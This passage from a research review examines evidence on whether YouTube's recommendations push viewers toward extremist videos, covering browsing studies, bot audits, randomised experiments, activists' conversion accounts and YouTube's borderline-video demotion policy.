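| The channel was extremist, not just alternative | 0.002% | 1.0% |

The biggest drop after the first row comes from leaving out people who already subscribed to the channel. Leaving them out makes sense if they found the channel through a friend. But if a recommendation led them to subscribe a year earlier, the test excludes the kind of viewer critics worry about. The test also covers only recommendations beside videos, so it misses extremist videos that people opened from the homepage. Chen and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit.

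The preprint by Chen and colleagues describes three of the paths that led to extremist channels. One participant watched a WIRED video about the peoples of Tolkien's Middle-earth, then followed a recommendation to "Ancient History of Ireland, Newgrange, Celts, Vikings" from Survive the Jive, a channel on the extremist list. Another searched for the conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza and went from one of his videos to PragerU, a conservative media organisation that is also on the list. The third went from an English Heritage video to one called "Stop The Steal.us", then to a video promoting claims of election fraud.

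The first path looks like a result of ordinary similarity, since people who like invented ancient peoples may well like real ones. It would pass the test even if the Irish video contained nothing extreme, because the label applies to the whole channel. The third path is closest to what Tufekci described, although a recommendation may not have led the viewer from English Heritage to "Stop The Steal".

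### Extremist videos beside extremist videos

Similarity is much easier to see when someone is watching an extremist video. Of the recommendations beside those videos, 41.1% led to another extremist video and about 13% led to alternative ones. Subscriptions explain part of this, but people with no known extremist subscription received more than half of all recommendations to extremist videos.

Viewers' choices strengthened the effect. Extremist or alternative videos made up 54.3% of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, but 73.8% of those that people followed. Beside alternative videos, the two shares were closer, at 50.3% and 53.7%. A simulation that follows recommendations without accounting for viewers' preferences would therefore underestimate how long the audience for extremist videos keeps watching them.

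Chen and colleagues also looked at the page each person visited just before a video. Alternative videos came just before 3.8% of views of extremist videos, while extremist videos came just before only 0.8% of views of alternative videos. The team suggests that people rarely moved from more extreme to less extreme videos in this way. But alternative channels had nearly six times as many views as extremist channels, so the traffic was roughly even, with about 24 moves towards the milder type per 100,000 video views and 19 towards the more extreme type.

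### Four years of browsing

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a far larger panel, run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen. The data covered 309,813 people who visited YouTube on a desktop or laptop between January 2016 and December 2019, and more than 21 million video views. Most of that period came before YouTube began to demote borderline videos, so unlike the studies that used data from 2020, this one provides some evidence about the years when Tufekci and Cain were watching.

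The researchers took labels for 974 channels from the two 2019 studies of political channels. In an average month, an estimated 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel. The group that watched mainly far-right political videos did not grow over the four years, but far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. The share for "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps heavily with the intellectual dark web, grew faster, from 0.31% to 1.02%.

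To find out how people reached these videos, the researchers looked at the previous page in each person's browsing record.

| Type of video | Another YouTube video | YouTube homepage | Search | Channel page | Page outside YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right | 35.8% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 41.3% |
| Right | 37.7% | 7.2% | 9.1% | 4.2% | 40.2% |
| Anti-woke | 38.6% | 12.0% | 7.5% | 3.6% | 35.5% |
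| Centre | 32.0% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 1.7% | 40.2% |
| Left | 40.1% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 2.7% | 33.7% |

Viewers reached far-right videos from other YouTube videos slightly less often than they reached left-leaning ones that way. When people came to a right-wing or far-right video from a news site, that site was right-wing or far-right about half the time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasise that most far-right views did not follow another video. However, they count the homepage among the other routes, and YouTube fills the homepage with recommendations too. If we count views from both the homepage and other videos, recommendations could account for up to 44% of far-right views and 51% of left-leaning ones. These figures are uncertain because the data don't include which recommendations YouTube displayed, and someone with several tabs open may have come from a different page than the one recorded.

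The researchers then tested whether far-right viewing rises late in a session. In each session of at least 20 videos, they gave the first video a position of 0, the last a position of 1, and spaced the others evenly between them. If recommendations gradually pulled people to the far right, far-right videos would cluster near 1. Instead, these videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start in longer sessions. Far-right videos also made up a smaller share of longer sessions than of shorter ones. Chen and colleagues found no rise within sessions in 2020 either.

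This is good evidence against a general build-up, but opposite movements could cancel out. Suppose 100 people start with a far-right video they found on Breitbart, and 60 of them have moved on to music by the end. If 60 others have gone from the news to far-right videos, the number watching far-right videos is still 100, and the test would show no change even though 60 people had followed the path that critics describe.

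Slower changes like Cain's would show up only over months. From one month to the next, about 2% of people who mainly watched anti-woke channels switched to mainly watching far-right ones, while 6% of far-right viewers switched the other way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that anti-woke channels don't serve as a gateway to the far right. But when the anti-woke audience is three times as large as the far-right one, those percentages represent equal numbers of people. A single minute of political video in a month was also enough to place someone in a group, so a little viewing could change a person's category.

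Far-right viewers on YouTube were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people bring their existing preferences to YouTube, which seems the most natural explanation. The same pattern would also appear if YouTube got people interested in far-right material and they then looked for more elsewhere.

### Angry videos and hardening views

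This viewing data doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), by Chandio and Nithyanand, is unusual because it combines a year of viewing records with surveys from August 2021 and August 2022. In the surveys, 1,100 Americans said whether they would support a group that broke the law or used violence for their side of issues such as abortion and immigration. The researchers classed 158 people as having become substantially more extreme. Only 52 of them had enough recorded viewing to study, and the researchers compared them with 286 people whose views had stayed about the same.

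The people who became more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than the comparison group. But the anger in their videos fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% in the comparison group. We would expect the opposite if increasingly angry videos had driven the change. The statistical tests also overstate how certain these differences are, because the researchers drew many thousands of samples from the same 52 people's viewing.

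Chandio and Nithyanand also found that the channels these viewers watched especially heavily used 39.8% more angry language than the comparison channels. But 70% of the heavily watched channels were news channels, including CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, compared with 34% of the comparison channels, which included *The Kelly Clarkson Show*. The difference between news and entertainment could explain much of the gap.

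Finally, Chandio and Nithyanand tested whether changes in what channels produced came before changes in what people watched. For the group that became more extreme, anger in new videos helped predict anger in the videos they watched about three days later, and the reverse was also true. The researchers interpret this as a feedback loop. But 52 people can't have much influence on what CNN produces, so at best they stand in for a much larger audience. Channels and viewers reacting to the same events, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, could also produce this pattern. The researchers had no data on YouTube's recommendations, so the results don't show whether these led viewers to the angrier channels.

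### Recommendations people regretted

For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report videos they wished they hadn't seen. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed its browser extension, and volunteers in 91 countries reported 3,362 videos. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or should not have been recommended under them, so most reports concerned something less serious.

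Recommendations led to 71% of the videos that volunteers reported to Mozilla. YouTube has said that recommendations drive about 70% of all viewing time, so this share is roughly what we would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others. Mozilla's comparison of rates is more useful. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they reached by searching. Part of the gap may be because people who search have a better idea of what they are about to see.

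In 43.3% of the cases where Mozilla had a record of the videos a user had watched beforehand, the recommendation the user regretted was completely unrelated to them. One person went from an Art Garfunkel song to a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate. Another mostly watched wilderness survival videos but kept getting recommendations for extreme right-wing channels.

The research assistants judged only whether videos seemed related. Survival videos and right-wing channels may still share many viewers, so these cases aren't necessarily the opposite of a content rabbit hole, even though they look like it. The recommendation could equally have come from the person's older viewing history or from the video's popularity, since the reported videos gained views faster than the others the volunteers watched. Mozilla's data can't separate these explanations, but the reports show that people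 notice and dislike sudden jumps, which a study of gradual escalation would miss.

Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported regrets at a 60% higher rate, though Mozilla warns that reporting habits may differ between cultures. Still, both large browsing studies covered only Americans, so their reassuring averages may not apply elsewhere.

### How neo-Nazi activists remember it

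In *Red pill stories*, Karas (2025) studied people who did become extremists. They were activists in Patriotic Alternative, a British fascist group founded in 2019, who like to tell one another how they came to their beliefs. Karas transcribed about 1,100 hours of their livestreams and podcasts, searched for terms such as "red pill" and "journey", and added some written accounts. This produced 40 stories by 34 people. Social media played an important part in 33 of the stories, and 27 mentioned YouTube.

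Many describe moving gradually from conservative or libertarian commentators to openly neo-Nazi films, a progression that resembles a radicalization pathway. Karas told Byline Times, in *How YouTube's Algorithm Pushed People Into Neo-Nazism*, that the gateway channel these people named most often was Sargon of Akkad, which Ribeiro and colleagues had classed as alt-lite.

A few of the stories describe particular recommendations. An activist who calls himself Horus searched for "cultural Marxism", a conspiracy theory about left-wing intellectuals, and autoplay led him to a speech by the racist activist Jonathan Bowden on a British National Party channel. He says he "would never have clicked on that". Another man was folding washing when autoplay moved on to a white supremacist channel featuring the maker of a pro-Hitler film. Both men were briefly following recommendations much as a blind walk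 does, and their accounts are believable evidence that YouTube sometimes played such videos to people who hadn't chosen them.

It is much harder to show from memory that the videos changed the course of someone's life. Karas points out that converts tend to reinterpret their past to fit their new beliefs, and that these activists refer to each other's stories and comment on how much their own differ from the usual pattern. Mentioning "the algorithm" may have become part of that pattern. Someone who says autoplay revealed the truth to him also has little reason to dwell on the searches and clicks that came before it.

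The study also has no comparison group. Many people watched Sargon of Akkad and never joined a fascist group, and we don't know how often YouTube offered them the same next video. In the university's January 2026 announcement of the study, written by Lacroix, Karas calls the algorithm's role in these journeys "undeniable". The activists' stories support the claim that it helped deliver the material, but we can't tell from them whether the activists would have found it anyway. The activists now complain that YouTube no longer leads people to the far right as it once did, possibly because of its 2019 policy on borderline videos.

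### Small shares of a very large audience

Patriotic Alternative had around 500 members in March 2025, according to Byline Times, in a country of nearly 70 million people. A random sample of 1,181 Britons would most likely include none of them, and even a sample as large as Nielsen's would include about two. Studies of typical viewers and the stories of converts can therefore both be accurate, because people this rare would barely affect the studies' results.

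A small percentage can also represent a lot of people. Chen and colleagues found that 1.0% of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel when they subscribed to no such channel. The United States had about 258 million adults in 2020, so 1.0% would be 2.6 million people in less than half a year, with a margin of error from roughly 0.8 million to 4.6 million. Most of them presumably watched one video, on a topic such as Vikings or election fraud, and didn't pursue it further. If one in a thousand became a committed extremist, that would be 2,600 people, but nobody has measured that fraction and it could be far lower.

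Recommendation clicks that passed the strictest test made up only about 0.4% of views of extremist videos, while 46.6% of views came directly from pages outside YouTube, about 120 times as many. But views are a poor measure of first contact, because if a recommendation introduces someone to a channel and they subscribe and watch 200 more videos, the test counts at most one of the 201 views. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* makes a similar point, that Chen and colleagues' results do not rule out a role for recommendations in first exposing people to extremist videos.

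Rare cases can also do disproportionate harm. According to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, New Zealand's Royal Commission concluded that the man who murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019 had watched Stefan Molyneux's channel and donated to it. Caleb Cain started with the same channel and ended up on the left, so watching Molyneux clearly did not determine what either man became. To judge what a recommendation contributed, we would need to know what the same person would have watched without it. Later researchers tried to estimate this with bots built from real viewing histories.

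## Recommendations compared with what viewers would have chosen

Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat. In a count of clicks, the visit to the hat's page is attributed to the recommendation, although a person shopping for winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) uses this example to explain why click counts, which attribute roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity to recommendations, may greatly overstate their effect.

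A recommended white nationalist video makes a man's viewing more extreme only if he would otherwise have watched something milder. If he would have opened the same video from the channel's page, the recommendation made no difference, and if he would have found something more extreme, it made his viewing milder. Browsing records contain his click but not what he would have watched without the recommendation. Studies that use trained accounts, or volunteers who click recommendations by their position in the list, can't fill this gap because they measure only what YouTube offers.

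### Bots that copy real viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) attempts to compare YouTube's recommendations with what viewers would have chosen. It shares several authors with the four-year browsing study and uses Nielsen's records of what 87,988 Americans did on their computers between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers extracted 24,871 sequences of 120 videos from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140. About 66% of the sequences were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were mainly far right, so the researchers deliberately chose an unrepresentative set of 125 sequences, with 32 centrist ones and 93 with low, medium or high far-right viewing.

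For each history, four signed-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person and took 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations:

- the top recommendation beside the current video
- a random choice from the first 30 beside the video
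- a random choice from the first 15 on the homepage

The team repeated this up to three times per history to allow for random variation.

Each channel had a score for political slant, derived partly from Reddit data, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Channels that scored above 0.16 counted as far right. The label is based on distance from the average, so it doesn't mean that a channel supports white nationalism. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with earlier lists of left-wing and right-wing channels.

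### Milder than the viewers' own choices

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied the person. For centrists the difference was small, with an effect size below 0.2 according to Hosseinmardi and colleagues' 2023 preprint. The difference grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. The team fitted an equation to this difference, and the last row of the table shows the result for a person with 30 far-right videos.

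| | Top recommendation beside the video | Random one beside the video | Random one from the homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Added for each far-right video in the first 60 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gap with 30 far-right videos | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.107 |

A gap of 0.119 is about one and a half standard deviations, enough to move a viewer from the far right of the scale to the ordinary right or the centre. The last row is approximate because it leaves out adjustments for the person's other videos, which could change each figure by about 0.03, and because the published numbers are rounded.

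Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude from the starting gaps that the homepage is more moderate than the list beside the video. But for heavy far-right viewers, the three figures are too close to rank. The team's second experiment provides better evidence, as the homepages of far-right accounts in it were less partisan from the beginning.

The gap didn't change over the 60 videos, so following recommendations didn't lead to steadily more partisan viewing. YouTube also didn't seem to overreact to a short burst of far-right viewing. When a person had watched two to four far-right videos among the last six before the bots separated, the person's own later choices were generally more partisan than the recommendations by a wider margin than usual. The results were similar for far-left viewers, and for the 17 heaviest far-right histories when the bots also subscribed to the person's three most visited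 channels. The recommended videos weren't consistently more popular than the ones people chose, which suggests that a simple bias towards popular videos doesn't explain why the recommendations were more moderate.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations alone would not have kept far-right viewers watching as much far-right video as they usually do, but weaker evidence that these viewers would have watched just as much without recommendations. Suppose five of the 20 videos in a recommendation list are far right. A bot that clicks at random picks one of the five 25% of the time, while a person who wants far-right videos picks one every time. The study attributes the whole difference to the person's preference, even though YouTube recommended every video in the list. In the browsing that Chen and colleagues recorded, people followed recommendations to extremist and alternative videos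 more often than those videos' share of the recommendations would predict.

As in the earlier audits, an average could also hide rare events. The 32 centrist histories produced roughly 15,000 videos chosen by recommendation, and 20 extreme ones among them would hardly have changed the average.

### How long earlier viewing lasts

In the second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. After about 30 centrist videos, the recommendations shown beside the video matched those of someone who had been centrist all along. Far-right suggestions disappeared between the 30th and 40th centrist video, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 far-right videos.

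The homepage took longer to adjust. Its average slant became neutral after roughly 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and a longer history of far-right viewing slowed their decline.

At the rate Caleb Cain was watching in 2016, 30 videos would take less than three days. So a viewer who wants to stop watching far-right videos can quickly change the recommendations beside the video, though the homepage will keep suggesting far-right ones. But the bots stopped watching far-right videos entirely, and someone who still watches one every evening might never see the suggestions fade.

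The researchers also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, playing each video for half as long as the person had watched it. They doubt that this changed the results much but can't rule it out. The tests date from early 2023, so their results may not apply to PLUM.

### Why random clicking can exaggerate

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why audits seemed to find that YouTube's recommendations favoured extreme videos when browsing records showed that most people reached those videos in other ways. They simulated 600 viewers, ordered from left to right, and 600 videos, of which 75 were far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Centre videos appealed to a wide range of viewers, while far-right videos appealed mainly to viewers at the far right.

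The recommender used collaborative filtering, which means that it worked only from records of who watched what. It compared viewers, as the systems before Amazon's did, so it wasn't an item-to-item method in the strict sense. For viewer i, it found the ten people with the most similar histories and gave each unwatched video j the score

score(i, j) = Σₖ [ cos(i, k) × s(k, j) ] / Σₖ cos(i, k)

The sums cover those ten people. Here cos(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the histories of viewers i and k, and s(k, j) is 1 if viewer k has watched video j and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of the ten who have watched the video, weighted by their similarity to viewer i.

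A small example shows why random clicks can lead to niche videos. Suppose nine people watch news videos and three watch fringe videos. Each news viewer has seen four of twelve news videos, and any two news viewers have exactly one video in common. The three fringe viewers have all seen the same four fringe videos. Every video then has three viewers, so all are equally popular.

A newcomer watches two videos at random, one news and one fringe. Six people have watched one of those videos, three news viewers and three fringe viewers, and all six are equally similar to the newcomer. All three fringe viewers have watched the other three fringe videos, so each of those scores 3/6, or 0.5. No two news viewers share another video, so no other news video scores more than 1/6, or about 0.17. The three remaining fringe videos go to the top of the newcomer's list because of one random click.

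A newcomer who dislikes fringe videos would have skipped the fringe video and watched a second news video. The newcomer would then have no watched videos in common with any fringe fan, so every fringe video would score 0. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry could benefit from random clicks in the same way.

In the full simulation, viewers who clicked at random saw more and more videos from both extremes wherever they started. For those who began with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so their share of recommendations started roughly where random picks would have put it and ended about a third higher.

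When simulated viewers chose according to taste, those who started in the centre rarely saw or picked anything extreme. Those who started on the far right picked far-right videos, but no more often than if they had chosen by taste from the whole catalogue. Compared with that baseline, the recommender reduced extreme viewing.

That standard favours the recommender, because nobody could choose from the whole catalogue without recommendations. A viewer with a mild taste for far-right videos might never have heard of any without them. The recommender could introduce several and still count as reducing extreme viewing, as long as the viewer watched fewer than they would have chosen if they had known about every video. The model also assumes that tastes never change, so it can't represent a person whom the videos persuade.

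Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters. They compare their result to an existence proof, since it shows that a simple model can produce both findings at once. The conflict they set out to explain has since shrunk. They relied on the 2022 preprints of two audits, one by Haroon and colleagues and one by Brown and colleagues, and the published versions of both report no meaningful rise in average extremity.

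Evidence from Netflix fits the idea that recommendations don't mainly benefit niche material. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used the service's data, including an experiment that randomly altered recommendations. They found that titles of middling popularity gained more than the biggest hits or very niche titles. But Netflix selects its catalogue, and even its least popular titles are very different from a fringe political channel.

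### Assigning recommendations at random

A randomised experiment provides the missing comparison directly, because it assigns recommendations by chance. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four such experiments, which Liu and colleagues ran between 2021 and 2024 with 8,883 Americans. The first was about gun control and the others about the minimum wage.

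In the first three experiments, participants used a site that looked like YouTube. They watched a seed video, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. This took 23 minutes on average. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube, but the researchers adjusted the mix of viewpoints in the recommendations. A balanced list had two videos from each side of the debate, and a slanted list had three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Participants with liberal or conservative views on the issue got a seed video that matched their views, and moderates got one from either side at random.

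A slanted list has a limited effect on someone who clicks at random. The chance of picking a video from the seed's side is 75% at the first choice, but anyone who picks one from the other side then gets three videos from that side. The chance therefore falls to 62.5% at the second choice, 56.3% at the third and 53.1% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, 12 points above the 50% that a balanced list would give.

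The real effect on choices was 12 points for conservatives and 6 for liberals. Slanted lists also changed how long some moderates watched. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer, and in another, those who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less.

Opinions moved much less. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and produced a 0.05 shift in moderates who had started with a conservative video. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question.

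The fourth experiment tested escalation by showing 1,032 participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing series had no detectable extra effect compared with the constant one. Moderates did shift slightly towards whichever side they watched, so the experiment could detect some persuasion. The researchers also analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube had actually linked, and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

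These experiments are strong evidence against large, immediate effects on most people. An exposure of 23 minutes is also fairly long for this kind of research. The median exposure in comparable experiments from the same journal was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found effects on opinion.

But the experiments can't exclude the slow process that Tufekci and Cain described. The researchers measured opinions only once after the session, so they can't tell whether a shift of 0.05 would fade by the next morning or build up over hundreds of evenings. Views can change over longer periods. In the surveys behind *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, people's willingness to support law-breaking or violence rose by an average of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale in one year, although that figure uses only the one of two issues on which each person's views changed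 more.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed a small group of unusually susceptible people. They avoided topics such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, and even an extreme video about the minimum wage is a poor substitute for a neo-Nazi film. The recommendations on their site didn't depend on what anyone had previously watched on YouTube.

### When recommendations have already shaped the history

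The bot experiments use a person's recorded viewing to measure what that person wants, but earlier recommendations led to some of that viewing. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) warns that this influence affects any study that draws conclusions about people's behaviour from such records.

Suppose that without recommendations, a woman would have watched videos with an average slant of 0.05. Over two years, YouTube recommends several far-right channels to her, and she now watches them by choice, which brings her average to 0.20. A bot copies her history, follows the recommendations and reaches an average of 0.12. The experiment would measure the recommendations as 0.08 milder than her preferences. That is true of her next 60 videos, but over the two years recommendations made her viewing 0.15 more partisan. The experiment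 would give the same result if she would have reached 0.30 without recommendations.

This seems the most serious objection to the claim that YouTube moderates what people watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention the feedback between viewers and recommendations in their introduction, but not in their list of limitations. If a bot had copied Cain's viewing in 2016, all his far-right habits would have counted as his own taste, including any that began with a recommendation.

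The objection also applies to *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), which tested recommenders on film and fan-fiction data. Personalised methods raised the share of items with content warnings the least, and in some cases lowered it, but these changes were measured against each person's own history.

Despite the objection, the bot study still shows that viewing didn't become more partisan over 60 recommended videos, and that the list beside the video adjusted within about 30. If older recommendations still affected viewing in 2022, they probably did so mostly through the tastes and habits people had acquired, and through the homepage, which adjusted more slowly. The objection doesn't apply to the randomised experiments, because random assignment spreads people with different histories evenly across the groups, but these experiments cover only one short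 session.

Simulations can run for much longer. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners who sometimes followed recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves, while the recommenders regularly retrained on their choices. One of the recommenders used item-to-item similarity. At the end, people who followed more recommendations could appear to have more varied habits, even though everyone's habits had become less varied over time.

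A single snapshot could therefore misrepresent a long process. But the simulation doesn't show that recommendations caused the narrowing, because following more of them changed the level of variety more than its rate of decline. When simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from things they had already bought or played often, which could narrow their habits without any recommender.

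Another approach is to fix the viewer's preferences before the platform can influence them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) did this on the social network X with 1,120 accounts run by language models. Each model had one of 14 personalities drawn from census and political survey data, and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. Over 24 days after the 2024 US presidential election, X's personalised feed showed more toxic, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. The method hasn't settled how YouTube's recommendations compare with what viewers would have chosen, and a language model playing a conservative may not behave like a real one.

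*The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes an ongoing experiment that comes closer to what the question requires. For three months, a browser extension replaces some of the personalised YouTube recommendations shown to a randomly chosen group with the generic ones a logged-out visitor would see, while the other participants see their usual recommendations. The study has 500 American participants. If about 6% of them watch an extremist channel, as in Chen and colleagues' sample, that would be only 30 people across both groups, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect on extremist viewing.

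## Attempts to weaken the links to extreme videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline videos, such as those promoting fake miracle cures, claiming the earth is flat, or making blatantly false claims about the September 11 attacks. The change applied to less than 1% of the content on the site and started with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed online and searchable, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

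### How the demotion works

Human raters follow public guidelines to judge which videos are borderline. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019), each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. The ratings are used to train software that reviews hundreds of thousands of hours of video every day.

YouTube hasn't said at which stage of the recommender it demotes borderline videos. If it demotes them during ranking, a fringe rant could keep its high co-watch score with a television interview but no longer be recommended alongside it.

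In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the watch time these videos got from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the US. By December, the company put the fall at 70%. That figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January and covers only recommendations to people who didn't subscribe to the channel.

The 70% fall in viewing through such recommendations doesn't measure how much less borderline video people watched in total. If Americans had been watching 100 hours of it, 30 of them this way, that fall would cut the 30 hours to 9 and the total to 79, a drop of only 21%. YouTube published neither the total hours nor the hours from these recommendations, though it said that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing. It presumably identified the videos with its own software, so any the software missed wouldn't be counted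 in either period.

YouTube later set a goal of keeping views of borderline videos that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. This isn't very strict, because in the browsing that Chen and colleagues recorded in 2020, views of extremist channels by any route made up 0.51% of the total.

### An outside check

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tested the company's claim from outside. Chaslot is the former YouTube engineer whose tracking of recommendations Tufekci had cited. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software, running without cookies, opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 recommendations. They analysed the 1,000 most recommended videos each day, which gave them over eight million recommendations.

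A classifier used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments to estimate how likely the video was to promote a conspiracy theory. In a test on 340 videos, 78% of those it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones.

The share of conspiratorial recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly dropped to 3% in early June 2019, which is close to the fall YouTube reported. The team also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, since more people see the recommendations beside a popular video. The weighted share peaked at almost 6%, reached its lowest point in May 2019 and then climbed. By the end of the study, it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the policy.

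The 40% and 70% figures could both be right because they measure different things. YouTube measured watch time for all borderline videos, whereas Faddoul and colleagues measured how often conspiracy videos appeared beside news. Both comparisons start from January 2019, shortly after what the researchers call a conspiracy boom, so part of the fall might have happened without any new policy.

YouTube seems to have demoted conspiracy videos unevenly. The team found few recommendations for videos on the three subjects in YouTube's announcement, and none for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus. But YouTube kept recommending videos about ancient aliens, end-of-the-world prophecies and QAnon. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from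 less than 0.5% to 25%.

Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube was exempting some large channels. Their classifier may explain part of the increase, though. Comments and their tone made up 64% of its weighting, so a sober documentary about the pyramids could get a high conspiracy score if believers in ancient aliens filled the comments. The team also found that the classifier sometimes flagged videos that debunk conspiracy theories.

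Conspiracy videos still led to other conspiracy videos more often than ordinary videos did. This effect weakened roughly in line with the overall fall in recommendations of conspiracy videos, so the demotion seems to have made them less common without removing the tendency to recommend more of the same. Faddoul and colleagues had no data on personalised recommendations, which may have changed at a different pace.

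### The policy in 2026

YouTube has changed its public description of the policy several times. By March 2021, it had extended the reductions to every country where it operates. In January 2022, it said it would not proactively recommend a borderline video to anyone who hadn't subscribed to the channel, which is stricter than demotion. In mid-2025, it still described the reductions and still had the goal of 0.5%.

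By late 2026, that description was gone. YouTube's *Our Policies* now covers the removal of videos that break the rules and the conditions for earning advertising money. *External evaluators and recommendations*, a current help page, confirms that outside raters still help train and evaluate recommendations. Neither page mentions borderline videos. YouTube may well still demote such videos, since companies often simplify these pages. But it no longer commits to doing so on its main policy page, and its last published figure for the effect dates from 2019.

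### Buttons for unwanted recommendations

Viewers can also try to change their own recommendations with YouTube buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". YouTube published a guide to these controls in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's hidden controls* (2026).

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the controls with 139 simulated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos of one kind (alt-right, anti-religious, left-wing or right-wing), then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The team recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video at three points: before the viewing, after it, and after the 40 actions. For the recommendations beside a video, each account opened the same on-topic video every time.

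The table shows the average change in the topic's share of recommendations over the 40 actions.

| Action | Homepage | Beside the video |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% | −9% |
| Delete a watched video from the history | −77% | −20% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | −2% |
| Dislike a watched video | −45% | +24% |
| Watch neutral news | −38% | −1% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% | −17% |
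| Only refresh the homepage | +32% | −2% |

"Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" significantly reduced homepage recommendations on the topic for all four kinds of video. "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated recommendations from the channels it was applied to, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16% to 24% of recommendations. None of the actions had a significant effect on the recommendations beside the video.

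The likely reason is the influence of the video that was playing. Before the accounts had watched anything else, 41% of the recommendations beside the left-wing videos were left-wing, and after 40 left-wing videos the share was 42%. If viewing history adds so little, erasing it or objecting to it can't remove much. The team points to an earlier audit in which accounts got fewer conspiracy recommendations after watching debunking videos, but those accounts were also playing a debunking video when the researchers recorded the recommendations.

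This fits the "recency bias" that Chandio and colleagues found, and the volunteers' experience in the clicking task. But the history did matter for some topics. The right-wing share of recommendations beside right-wing videos rose from 12% to 28% after the 40 videos. The test was also too small to rule out useful effects. With five accounts for each action and topic, a fall would be statistically significant only if nearly all five accounts moved the same way. Anti-religious recommendations beside the video fell from 28% to 6% after the accounts watched neutral news, and even that wasn't significant.

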